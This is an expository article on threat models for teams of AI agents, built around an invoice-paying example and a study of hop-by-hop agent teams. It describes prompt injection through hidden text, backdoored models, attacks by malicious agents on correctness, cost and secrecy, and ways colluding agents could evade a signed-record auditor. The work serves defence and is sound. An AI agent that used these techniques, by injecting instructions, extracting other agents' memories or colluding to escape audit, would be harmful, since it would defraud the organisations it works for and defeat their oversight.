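# Threat models for teams of AI agents whose members may be compromised but do not collude

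## What a threat model for a team of AI agents contains

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, which parts of a system are assumed to be trustworthy, and which threats are left out. Companies have begun to give work to teams of AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks with little supervision, and these teams need their own threat models. One member may be compromised while the rest work as intended, or several may be compromised at once. When several are compromised, the threat depends heavily on whether they act together, and many analyses assume that they don't.

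In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a guide for people who write internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) say that a threat model should identify the threats of concern and explicitly rule others out of scope. Some threats have to be excluded because an attacker with enough determination and resources can defeat nearly any system. Their own model of the internet trusts the computers at both ends of a conversation and gives the attacker almost complete control of the channel between them. In a team with a compromised agent, the attacker controls one of the ends, even if the channel is secure. Rescorla and Korver call protection in that situation extraordinarily difficult and suggest only that the damage can be limited.

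### Agents and the two kinds of team

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) wrapped in software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts with its tools, and observes the result. The surrounding software turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and turns the results back into text. The model receives its owner's orders and the contents of a stranger's PDF through the same text input, which causes many problems.

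A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect one another's actions or knowledge. They may do so through messages, or just through a folder that two agents both read and write. Several agents may be copies of a single design.

Teams divide work in two main ways. In one, a coordinator (often called an "orchestrator") splits the job, assigns the pieces and combines the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the workers generally can't see the whole task, so a coordinator's mistake affects everything downstream. In the other, called a swarm, there is no central control, and agents pass tasks and findings to one another and decide among themselves who does what. Members of either kind of team tend to have fixed roles. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka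 and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) distinguishes planners, executors that carry out the steps, and verifiers that check what the others produce. Deliberately built teams were still rare in companies in mid-2026, according to Reid and colleagues. The main exception was coding tools, in which a coordinator already starts worker agents to handle sub-tasks in parallel.

### A team that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses a coordinator agent and five worker agents to process invoices. Invoices are a convenient example because it is obvious what a thief would want.

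- The reader extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account from each invoice.
- The matcher compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note.
- The account checker looks for the bank account in the company's supplier register and on the supplier's website.
- The approver applies the spending limits.
- The payer sends the money through the bank's payment tool.

The workers never message each other. Each reports to the coordinator, which releases a payment only when the matcher, the account checker and the approver have all passed the invoice. The payment tool accepts only the amount and account that the coordinator has released. An outside firm runs the account checker. The other four workers all run on the same language model.

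Reid and colleagues want organisations to apply the old accounting rule of separated duties to agents, under which no single actor should be able both to start a consequential action and to approve it. For example, a forged invoice for a modest sum has to get past the matcher, which will find no purchase order, and the account checker, which will find an unknown account. The theft can succeed if both of these agents are compromised, but not if only one is.

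### How an attacker compromises one agent

A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an attacker controls or has altered. The easiest way to compromise an agent is through what it reads. For example, a supplier could add a line of white text to a delivery note, invisible to a person, telling any AI system to report that the note matches its purchase order. The agent checking the note reads that line along with everything else and may follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) rank malicious input among the most common approaches of individual attackers in the real world, and worry about how little skill it takes. *ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks that spread from one agent to the rest of a team, also includes text injected into an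 agent's memory and the descriptions of its tools.

An agent can also be compromised through the model itself. A developer may deploy an unverified model that contains a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into the model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as a certain supplier number. Tests that don't include the trigger will miss it. In the invoice team, a tampered model would affect four workers at once.

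The last route needs no break-in, because whoever operates an agent can rewrite its standing instructions. An and colleagues include attackers of this kind, who act as an agent's provider and manipulate its internals. He and colleagues expect the risk to grow as protocols for communication between agents bring members from different sources, some of them unverified, into one system. The firm behind the account checker could rewrite that agent's instructions, and the company sees only the agent's answers, not the instructions it runs on.

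An attacker can also alter the messages between agents without compromising any of the agents. This is an attack on the channel, and it needs different remedies than a compromised agent does.

### The parts, filled in

Authors divide the threat model in slightly different ways. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on agent teams, uses the attacker's goal, background knowledge and capabilities. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ask for the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, along with the party and property to be protected. The table combines these with the trusted parts and the exclusions, and shows each for the invoice team.

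| Part | Question it answers | Invoice team |
|---|---|---|
| Protected property | What must stay true? | The company pays only genuine invoices, into the right account |
| Goal | What does the attacker want? | Payment of one forged invoice |
| Position | Where does the attacker start? | Outside, sending in documents, or inside, running the account checker |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know? | The workers' roles and the order of the checks, but not their exact instructions |
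| Abilities | What can the attacker change? | What up to two workers read, their models, or their standing instructions |
| Persistence | How long does the compromise last? | One invoice, or until someone replaces the worker |
| Trusted components | What can the attacker not control? | The coordinator, the payment tool and the supplier register |
| Out of scope | What does the analysis ignore? | A compromised coordinator, altered messages, and two compromised workers acting on a joint plan |

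A small change to one row can change whether an attack succeeds. For example, the attacker might be a genuine supplier whose goal is to get paid for goods that never arrived. Separation of duties stopped the forger, but it doesn't stop this supplier, who already has a purchase order and an account in the register and so needs to compromise only the matcher.

Yang and colleagues sort attackers by position into outsiders, ordinary users, members of the team, and those who control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator, but they warn that two attackers in the same position may differ in what they can alter. He and colleagues sort attackers by knowledge. A black-box attacker knows no more than a regular user, a white-box attacker can see everything, and grey-box attackers fall in between. The invoice thief will usually be grey-box, because anyone who has worked in an office can guess that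 somebody matches invoices to purchase orders.

Two published attackers show why the abilities row matters. *MESA* (2026) studies which communication channels most need protection. Its attacker knows the team's layout, roles and tasks, and can push harmful content through some of the channels, but cannot edit an agent's model or standing instructions during a run. The attacker in *TAMAS* can compromise one or more agents by writing hostile standing instructions for them. A defence that stops the *MESA* attacker may never have been tested against an agent that was hostile from its first message.

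Trusted components are the parts that the analysis assumes the attacker cannot control. *SentinelAgent* (2025), which proposes an agent to monitor the rest of a team, treats the monitor as trusted and gives it privileged access to the system's records. This is a reasonable starting assumption, since any defence has to trust some component, but the results do not apply if an attacker controls the monitor.

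### Number, independence and collusion

One row of the invoice table limits the compromised agents to "up to two workers", and another excludes a joint plan. The table doesn't specify how the workers were compromised. The number of compromised workers, whether they collude, and how they were compromised are separate assumptions, but the literature often treats them as one.

The number assumption caps how many agents are compromised. An and colleagues set the cap at one because a larger share might break the guarantees of fault-tolerant systems and would need a stronger assumption. The effect of a cap also depends on which roles the compromised agents hold. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) put an unaligned copy of the model in chosen roles and tested the team on 159 harmful requests. In a team that worked as a chain, one bad agent in the role of Solver gave an attack success rate (the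 share of trials in which the attacker's goal is reached) of 42.77%, about the same as the 40.88% from three bad agents in the downstream roles. In the invoice team, a compromised matcher and account checker can get a forged invoice paid, but a compromised reader and payer can't. Yang and colleagues point out that some systems create new agents as they run, so a claim about a fraction of the team is incomplete until someone defines who belongs to it.

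Two compromises are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the chance of the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five workers has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that three or more workers are compromised is about 0.12%, and a cap of two looks safe. Now suppose that for the four workers on the shared model, the whole 5% comes from tampering with that model. Those four are then always compromised together, so the chance of three or more is 5%, roughly forty times higher, although each worker's own chance is unchanged. A cap on the number of compromised workers therefore often depends on an unstated assumption of independence.

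Once compromised, agents collude if they act on a joint plan, whether agreed in advance or while running. Suppose a thief sends in a forged invoice and plants the same instruction in the delivery note that the matcher reads and on the fake supplier's website that the account checker reads. The instruction is to treat a certain reference number as already verified. Both workers follow it, so the coordinator receives passes from two separate checks and releases the money.

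The thief made one plan beforehand, and the matcher and the account checker carried it out without ever exchanging a message, so a guard on the traffic between them would find nothing. Examining the workers one at a time may not help much either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an evaluation of either agent in isolation finds only routine tickets and routine refunds.

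Non-collusion is a strong assumption because it excludes both secret signals between agents and a single attacker who controls two agents and directs them at the same target. The remaining cases mostly involve separate attackers with separate aims.

Each assumption can hold while another fails. Suppose hidden text compromises the matcher and, separately, a corrupt employee at the outside firm rewrites the account checker. The compromises are independent, but if the two attackers later find each other and agree to split the proceeds, their agents collude. Or suppose a flaw in the shared model lets certain wording override any standing instruction, and the flaw becomes widely known. One fraudster uses it on the matcher to pass a padded bill, and another uses it on the approver to lift a spending limit for a different supplier. The compromises share a cause, so they are not independent, but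 the fraudsters have no joint plan and may even get in each other's way. Finally, three unrelated attackers might each compromise one worker for unrelated reasons. That exceeds the cap of two, though independence and non-collusion still hold.

Some events break several assumptions at once. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe a backdoor in openly available model weights that lets agents built on the same model coordinate through hidden signals. One tampered file would then be both the common cause of the compromises and the means of collusion. The two researchers wrote to fill gaps in the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software-security organisation. In their assessment, the guide covered such backdoors only in part and did not model covert coordination that emerges among agents.

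This blurring of terms affects how experiments should be read. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, put two malicious agents in a team of five that answered multiple-choice questions by majority vote. The attack succeeded in 67.19% of cases on average when the two adapted to each other's arguments, and in 61.42% when they acted "independently". But even in the independent condition, a single attacker controlled both agents and success meant getting the team to choose one wrong answer picked in advance, which is already a joint plan by the definition above. The gap of about six points therefore measures what the attacker gains from adjusting the plan during the discussion, not what it gains from having a plan.

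In *SwarmLeak*, Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared one attacker with four that shared a private channel. The lone attacker and the group each tried to persuade an agent to post confidential records, using the same total budget of text. The four attackers did no better than the one. This is a useful result about budgets, but the experiment changed both the number of attackers and their ability to collude, and the researchers acknowledge that it can't separate the two effects.

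*Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) uses "collusion" more broadly, to include implicit collusion, in which agents converge on a cooperative strategy without communicating, as when simulated competitors divide up a market. This can happen without an attacker or a plan, so it is a different hazard from two compromised agents carrying out an attacker's instructions.

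### Three positions

A threat model that allows for several compromised agents must also include an assumption about how they behave. It can assume that they do not collude, so each acts alone, which Luo and colleagues describe as the prevailing assumption in earlier studies. It can limit only the number of compromised agents and let them do anything, including collude; researchers call such agents Byzantine. Or it can assume that all the compromised agents follow a single plan. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that threat models for teams of robots should include compromised and colluding members by default.

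For the invoice team, the three positions differ on whether a flaw that affects the matcher is likely to affect the approver too, and whether poisoned examples in one worker's training data affect only that worker. They also differ on how much assurance a signed message gives when the signer is compromised, and how much protection remains if the coordinator is compromised.

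## The case for assuming that compromised agents do not collude

The non-collusion assumption is most plausible when different organisations run the agents. In the invoice team, a supplier who hides text in a delivery note and a corrupt employee of the outside firm have probably never met. To collude, they would have to find each other, agree on one invoice to push through, and each trust a stranger who is committing fraud.

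Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova (2011), in *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation*, make a similar argument about cloud computing. Collusion may be infeasible or cost too much, or it may be prevented by law, physical barriers or conflicting interests. Separate attackers may also lack the means to break into the same system, as in their example of malware spreading through a network and a dedicated attacker. These reasons apply well to agents with separate operators, but poorly to the four invoice workers that share a model. Kamara and colleagues give reasons to expect little collusion, but they don't measure how much there is.

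The assumption is also supported by how little an attacker can see from inside a single agent. The account checker receives a supplier's name and bank account, but nothing about what the matcher has been doing. Two attackers who are willing to cooperate might control agents in the same team without noticing each other.

Assuming that compromised agents do not collude also reduces the work of analysis. A team of four agents contains four possible lone attackers and eleven possible groups of two or more, while a team of ten contains ten lone attackers and 1,013 groups. Each group can also divide up an attack in many ways. A researcher can list what a lone attacker might try and test every item, but cannot realistically do the same for the groups. Studies of federated learning, in which many parties train one model together, have also started from a single non-colluding attacker.

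Defences against weaker attackers also tend to reduce performance less. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, studied a central registry that decides which agents may contact which. They protected it with several copies that had to agree on every operation, so that an attacker could fully control some of the copies without corrupting the result. With this protection, the registry handled about 1% of its original traffic for the most common requests. It kept about 95% with monitoring and about 85% with auditing, although these methods detect most attacks and don't prevent them all. The 1% figure comes from protecting one central service against Byzantine copies, so it gives only a rough idea of how much performance a team of agents would lose by dropping the assumption of non-collusion.

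### One adversary for each party

Cryptographers have a precise version of the assumption from secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their private inputs to one another. In the standard analysis, one adversary controls every corrupted party and sees everything they see. Canetti and Vald (2012) consider this an over-simplification in *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries*, because the corrupt parties in real life may have nothing in common.

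One model splits the adversary into local adversaries, one for each ordered pair of parties. Each handles one end of one line of communication. Local adversaries can't talk to each other directly, so anything they share has to pass through the environment, which stands for everything outside the protocol, or through a channel that the task provides.

A model with one adversary per party fails when an honest party has several conversations, although it would be simpler. Suppose A or B tells C something, and C passes it on to D without revealing which of them said it. An adversary who sees all of C's traffic could match the incoming message with the outgoing one and identify the source, even though C never misbehaved.

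The split model can detect a flaw that the standard one misses, so it is not simply a weaker version. A proof of this kind compares the real protocol with an ideal version run by a trustworthy party. The protocol counts as secure if a simulated attacker could achieve against the ideal version whatever the real attacker achieves against the protocol. In the standard model, a single simulated adversary stands in for the single real one, so it can automatically coordinate the corrupted parties. A protocol can therefore pass the test while letting corrupted parties communicate in ways that the ideal version would have forbidden, and modeling the adversaries as local exposes this communication.

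Kamara and colleagues are closer to what researchers on AI agents usually do, because they assume that some parties won't collude and ask what that makes possible. Suppose two banks want to count the customers they have in common. They agree on a secret random number, and each uses it to scramble its own data. One of them also scrambles the program that does the counting. An outside server runs the scrambled program and returns a scrambled answer, which only the banks can read. The other bank's work grows with the size of its data and of the answer, but not with the size of the program. At the time, the only known way to reduce the work by a comparable amount when the server might collude was fully homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data that was too slow for practical use. But if the server colludes with either bank, it learns the secret number and can read all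 of the other bank's data.

Assuming non-collusion also allows a privacy guarantee to be meaningful even when every party is corrupt, because each party has a separate adversary. A single adversary controlling all the parties would already know every secret, so the guarantee would protect nothing.

Non-collusion is awkward to define. Kamara and colleagues first require that adversaries share no information outside the protocol. That is enough for parties who follow the protocol, but a party that breaks the rules can hide information for another adversary inside an ordinary protocol message. Kamara and colleagues therefore add that no adversary willingly sends another anything useful. They also warn that such an assumption can be so strong that it implies the security it was supposed to help prove.

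Non-collusion usually has to be assumed because the protocol cannot enforce it. Alwen, Katz and colleagues, in *Collusion-Preserving Computation*, point out that a party can send an accomplice one bit by choosing a valid message that starts with a 0 or a 1. They note that when parties have ordinary channels to one another, no protocol for a non-trivial task can prevent this. The known remedies route all messages through a partly trusted mediator or use physical equipment such as envelopes and ballot boxes. Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, call the assumptions behind these earlier solutions too strong to realise in practice.

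A small leak can also make a larger one possible. Alwen and colleagues describe a mediator that accepts a long message from one party, returns a short random code, and gives the message to any other party that presents the code. Without outside contact, the second party has almost no chance of guessing the code. With an outside channel just wide enough for the code, the two can exchange a message twice as long as the channel alone could carry.

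AI agents write free text to each other, so compromised agents can easily hide information in their messages. Anyone who assumes that they don't collude has to justify this from what is known about the attackers and their interests, because the messaging system doesn't prevent collusion.

### Lone attackers in a team without a coordinator

Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, base both attacks and a defence on the assumption that compromised agents do not collude. Three of them also wrote the registry study. In their teams, a user gives a task to one agent, which does what it can, writes down what remains, and passes everything to whichever other agent looks best suited. This continues until an agent decides the task is finished and answers the user. The agents have separate operators, models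 and memories, which makes non-collusion about as plausible as it can be in a team.

A malicious agent may have been hostile when it joined, or may have been compromised by prompt injection during a run. It can send any message to anyone, ignore a task, or stall. It sees the user's task, the other agents' names and advertised skills, and whatever results have reached it. It can't forge another agent's messages, read traffic between others, or change their connections. Attacks on model weights, physical infrastructure and the user are out of scope. Several agents may be malicious at once, and each may behave arbitrarily badly, but they cannot collude. *Laws and colleagues* doesn't define collusion further, so it is unclear whether an ordinary delegation from one malicious agent to another would count.

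They ran the attacks on AgentNet, an existing hop-by-hop system, after switching off a feature that let agents read their neighbours' memories. The tasks came from HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that test whether agents pool what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado introduced it in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one task, four agents choose between three destinations in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, but only one knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The facts all four know point to a wrong answer, while the private facts together point to the right one, North Hill. Li and colleagues found that groups built on 15 earlier models averaged 30.1% accuracy, against 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts.

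Laws and colleagues used teams of four agents. The teams practised on 20 tasks and then faced 20 new ones, with five trials of each, so every attack had 100 runs per model. In each trial, one randomly chosen agent was the attacker. Without an attacker, teams running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol answered 91% correctly, and teams running Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, answered 38% correctly.

The table gives results for runs in which the task reached the attacker. For attacks on correctness, the percentage is the share of otherwise correct answers that the attack spoiled. For attacks on cost, the figures are running time and input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) as multiples of a clean run. For attacks on secrecy, the percentage measures how closely the extracted text matches the original.

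| Attack | What the malicious agent does | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correctness** | | | |
| Direct falsification | Gives the user a wrong answer | 100% | 100% |
| Delegated falsification | Tells another agent to give a wrong answer | 86% | 91% |
| Intermediate falsification | Passes on a wrong partial result | 46% | 86% |
| Task rewriting | Changes the user's task | 100% | 100% |
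| Trace tampering | Alters the list of completed work | 43% | 56% |
| **Cost** | | | |
| Weakest-link delegation | Always picks the least capable colleague | 2.7× time, 3.7× tokens | 2.3× time, 1.6× tokens |
| Livelock | Keeps sending the task out and asking for it back | 2.4× time, 3.5× tokens | 2.1× time, 2.3× tokens |
| Context bloat | Pads the task with useless text | 1.3× time, 7.7× tokens | 1.4× time, 1.5× tokens |
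| Self-appointed coordinator | Orders everyone to route work through it | 2.7× time, 5.8× tokens | 3.2× time, 4.1× tokens |
| **Secrecy** | | | |
| Memory extraction | Asks one agent for its stored past tasks | 94% | 55% |
| Collective memory extraction | Asks every agent in turn | 93% | 55% |
| Model fingerprinting | Asks which model an agent runs on | 66% | 52% |
| System prompt extraction | Asks for an agent's standing instructions | 1% | 33% |

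The 100% figure for direct falsification is unsurprising, since an agent that answers the user can answer wrongly. It also covers only runs in which the task reached the attacker, which were 71% of the relevant gpt-6.1-sol runs. One randomly placed attacker therefore spoiled about 71% of the answers that the team would have got right. The Qwen percentages for correctness are based on only about 19 to 25 runs each, because the model solved so few tasks to begin with.

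Memory extraction is the more worrying result. When the attacker simply asked, gpt-6.1-sol agents gave it nearly all the past tasks they had retrieved for the job. The same model almost never revealed its standing instructions, and Laws and colleagues attribute this to its training. Qwen leaked fewer memories, mainly because it refused more often.

### A signed record and an auditor

The defence rests on two standard tools. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. A hash is a short fingerprint of a message, made so that nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same one. Laws and colleagues use them to build a record of the whole job:

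1. The user writes an opening message with the task, an identifier, a deadline and a list of agents allowed to take part, and signs it.
2. Each agent does its share, then writes a message containing its result, the remaining work, the name of the next agent, and the hash of the message before. It signs this and adds it to the record.
3. The next agent checks the signatures and hashes before starting. It also checks that the user's conditions are unchanged, that the deadline hasn't passed, and that it hasn't already accepted this step.
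4. The last agent sends the answer and the full record to the user, who can pass the record to an auditor.

Each message contains the hash of the previous one, so deleting or altering a message breaks the chain. The extra computing takes very little time compared with running the language models, so Laws and colleagues recommend that every agent check the whole record at every step.

The auditor first repeats the cryptographic checks. These can't catch an agent that follows the protocol but lies, so a language model then reads a summary of each step: what the agent had to do, what it chose to do itself, what it produced, and what it passed on. The model also sees the number of hops and the time taken, and must name the malicious agent.

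Recall, the share of runs in which the auditor's list of suspects includes the attacker, averaged 98% across the thirteen attacks. Precision, which also accounts for how many agents are on the list, averaged 83%. The gap comes from four attacks that alter messages somebody else has signed: task rewriting, trace tampering, context bloat and the self-appointed coordinator. The next agent notices the broken signature immediately, but an outsider can't tell whether the sender broke it or the receiver is lying, so the auditor lists both, which halves the precision. In the other nine attacks, the language model names one agent, and it was right about 97% of the time. Its lowest score was 83%, on intermediate falsification.

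Recall depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. It averaged 64% on seven of the attacks with instructions adapted from Who&When, a benchmark for finding the agent responsible for an ordinary failure, and 96% with instructions written for malicious agents.

These numbers measure how well the auditor identifies an adversary when it is told that one exists, which is a narrower task than detection. Laws and colleagues say the task involves "at most one" adversary, but the prompt states that there is exactly one and requires the model to name somebody even if nobody looks guilty. Given a record with no adversary, it would accuse an honest agent every time. That is tolerable if users call the auditor only when they have good reason to suspect an attack, as intended, though a slow or wrong answer from the team can have innocent causes.

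The auditor also examined records from attacks on the undefended system, so the attackers weren't trying to evade the auditor. An attacker who knew about the signatures could, for instance, put the useless padding in its own part of the message, which it is allowed to sign. The cryptographic checks would then pass, and the language model would have to catch the attack.

### Which guarantees need the assumption

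Laws and colleagues assume sound signatures and hashes, honest users, a trusted auditor, and reliable delivery between honest agents. They also assume that compromised agents do not collude, though most of their proofs do not depend on that assumption.

*Trace integrity (Theorem 1).* Nobody can attribute a message to an honest agent that didn't sign it, or change what came immediately before a message that an honest agent did sign. The proof shows that doing either would require a forged signature or two messages with the same hash. Colluding agents are no better at this than a single agent, so the theorem still holds when agents collude. However, it protects only what honest agents have signed. Colluders can rewrite any steps after the last honest signature, because those steps carry only the colluders' signatures.

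*Replay (Lemma 1).* An honest agent carries out each step of a task at most once. It keeps its own list of the steps it has accepted, so the proof relies only on that agent being honest.

*Equivocation (Theorem 2).* If the auditor holds two different messages that one agent signed for the same step of the same task, that agent is malicious. An honest agent signs only one message per step, and nobody else can forge its signature. The result also holds when agents collude, so colluders can't frame an honest agent this way. But the auditor must first obtain both messages.

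*Broken links (Proposition 1).* If an agent rejects a message because a signature or hash is wrong, then either that agent or the sender is malicious. The proof assumes that both are honest and derives a contradiction, so it doesn't depend on what other agents are planning. It does require all agents to check the whole record, because an honest agent that checked only its immediate predecessor could unknowingly pass on earlier tampering and share the blame.

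*Missed deadlines (Theorem 3).* If a task never comes back, the auditor collects the longest valid record and blames the two agents at its last link, at least one of which must be malicious. The proof again depends only on whether those two agents are honest and on the assumptions about delivery and timeouts.

Colluders can still make the deadline theorem less useful. If one of them stalls the task, it and a partner can afterwards sign extra, backdated steps. The last of these records a delegation from the partner to an honest agent, though the partner never sent it. The auditor then blames the partner and the honest agent. The theorem still holds, because the partner is malicious, but the agent that stalled the task escapes blame. An agent that stalls the task without a partner can choose which honest agent is blamed with it, but it can't escape blame itself.

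A similar problem affects the plan for telling the two suspects apart. Laws and colleagues suggest that a reputation scheme would do this over time, because a malicious agent would keep appearing in broken links while honest agents built up clean histories. But three colluders could each reject one good message from the same honest agent, which would then appear in three broken links while each colluder appeared in only one.

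No theorem covers the language-model part of the auditor, and its results depend on more than non-collusion. The attacker model allows several malicious agents that act separately, but the auditor can name only one, and every test had only one to find.

### Two colluders with an honest agent between them

Laws and colleagues didn't study colluding agents, so the following analysis of their protocol is not one of their findings. Suppose the user gives a task to agent A, A passes it to B, B passes it to C, and C answers the user. A and C collude, and B is honest.

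A and C could collude to cut B out. A signs two versions of its step, one addressed to B and one to C. C ignores whatever B sends and finishes the job using A's direct message. The user receives one answer, with a record running from A to C that passes every cryptographic check. In the emergency task, if B is the agent that knows about the dam, the team may well send people across the bridge. C couldn't do this alone, because the record must contain a message that A signed and addressed to C.

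The auditor can counter this plan by asking every agent on the user's list for all the versions of the record it has seen. B hands over the message it got from A, and the auditor compares it with the one in the final record. The equivocation theorem then proves that A is malicious. It is harder to prove that C is malicious, because C can claim that B's message never arrived. The defense also depends on someone asking for these versions. If A had split the task between two honest agents, the user would normally have received two answers and known that something was wrong. Here C suppresses one branch, so the user gets no such warning.

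Lying together is simpler for A and C and probably works better. A misreports the fact that only A holds, and C reports a false fact of its own that is consistent with A's lie. There is only one record, every signature is valid, and all the agents' histories agree, so requesting the histories does not expose the lie. Detection then depends on the language model, which has to pick a single culprit. It can identify at most one of the two agents, and false partial results were already the attack it handled worst.

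A and C could also exchange private notes. Laws and colleagues argue that a branch of the task which never reaches an honest agent or the user "cannot affect honest execution or the result". This is the only step in their security analysis that clearly depends on non-collusion. A could send C instructions on such a branch, and C could follow them once B had passed it the task in the normal way. A and C would leave the branch out of the histories they gave the auditor, and B would never have seen it. They hardly need a secret branch, though, because the record carries A's signed message through B to C word for word. A can hide a codeword in that message, and the signatures ensure that it arrives intact.

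### Attack results and defence results

Assuming that compromised agents do not collude strengthens the study's attack results but has the opposite effect on the other half of the study. In the attack experiments, an agent with no accomplice and no view of its colleagues' messages extracted most of their relevant memories. An attacker with three accomplices can do the same by leaving them idle. An attack that works for a weaker attacker therefore applies to more real attackers.

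The reverse holds for defences, because an auditor that identifies lone attackers 98% of the time may do much worse against a colluding pair, and nothing in the experiment limits how much worse. Evidence for a defence covers only attackers no stronger than those in its tests or its proof. The proofs are less affected, since a theorem that never uses the non-collusion assumption still holds when attackers collude. Readers therefore have to check each guarantee separately rather than discount the whole defence because it lists non-collusion as an assumption.

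The rule about attacks holds only if the stronger attacker has everything the weaker one had. It also concerns the best an attacker could do, so a particular group may do no better than a lone attacker, as happened with the four attackers in the experiment by Farajidizaji and colleagues. The rule about defences has an exception in cryptography, where Canetti and Vald show that a security proof against one all-controlling adversary can fail to rule out leaks between separate attackers.

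The missing experiment on the auditor would take few resources. It would use the same four-agent teams, with two colluding attackers in some runs and none in others, and the instructions would let the auditor name any number of agents, including zero.

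## The case for limiting only how many agents are compromised

An analyst who can't rule out collusion can still assume that at most f of the n agents are compromised. Those f may do anything, including follow a joint plan. Such agents are called Byzantine, after Lamport, Shostak and Pease's *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). In the paper, generals of the Byzantine army surround a city and must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but can communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals follow an agreed algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish", including telling one colleague to attack and another to retreat.

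The problem reduces to a single general, the commander, sending an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. Once the generals can do this, each can take a turn as commander and announce his own opinion. The loyal generals then all hold the same list of opinions and can decide by majority vote.

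The main result concerns unsigned messages. These arrive unaltered, and the receiver knows who sent them and can tell if one is missing. But a general can lie about what another general told him. Under these conditions, the loyal generals can cope with f traitors only if there are more than 3f generals in total.

### Why three generals fail and four succeed

Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, and he tells Lieutenant 1 that he received an order to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because a loyal commander ordered it.

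In the second case the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and each lieutenant truthfully reports his order to the other. Lieutenant 1 now has the same two messages as before, "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from his colleague. He can't tell the cases apart, so he attacks again. Lieutenant 2 can't rule out that the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 is lying, so he retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants end up doing opposite things.

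More rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep his story consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. They refer to a rigorous proof published earlier.

A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he received, and each follows the majority of the three values he now holds, or retreats if there is no majority. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each get the true order from the commander and from each other, so it is the majority whatever Lieutenant 3 claims. If the commander is the traitor, he may send three different orders, but then all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received, so they end up with the same three values and make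 the same decision.

The impossibility extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would work for them too, which contradicts the result that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. With seven generals and two traitors a solution exists, but the lieutenants must also report what others reported to them, and the number of messages grows from 9 to 156.

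In a later note on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport credits Shostak with the four-processor algorithm and Pease with the general one, and says the paper's main purpose was to give the problem its name. The paper also shows that unforgeable signatures remove the one-third limit.

### What collusion adds

Within the limit, the guarantee holds whether or not the attackers collude. The proof for seven generals counts how many loyal generals support each value, and it doesn't depend on why a traitor sent a particular message. Any joint plan produces some set of messages from the traitors to the loyal generals, and the theorem covers every possible set, so an analyst who relies on it doesn't need to know whether the attackers are coordinating. The guarantee is therefore strictly stronger than one that covers the same number of attackers, f, but assumes they don't collude.

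The guarantee covers only agreement, though, and Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost equally divided, and that neither choice could then be called bad. This argument suits generals choosing between attack and retreat better than a company deciding whether to pay an invoice, where one choice may be wrong even if the honest agents are almost equally divided.

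Limiting the number of compromised agents also does not protect secrets. The memory-extraction attacks that Laws and colleagues ran needed only one malicious agent making polite requests, and the other agents cannot undo a leak by voting.

### What justifies the limit

A theorem that assumes at most f compromised members is useful only to someone with reason to believe that assumption. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives the best-known method for tolerating f compromised members among ordinary computers. It runs several copies of a service, called replicas, which execute the same requests in the same order. The user accepts a result once f+1 replicas have returned it, because at least one of them must be honest.

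They also need 3f+1 replicas. Up to f replicas may never reply, so the system has to proceed after hearing from n−f of them. But the silent ones might be honest but slow, so f of those that did reply could be faulty. The remaining replies, at least n−2f, are honest and have to outnumber the f faulty ones, so n must be greater than 3f.

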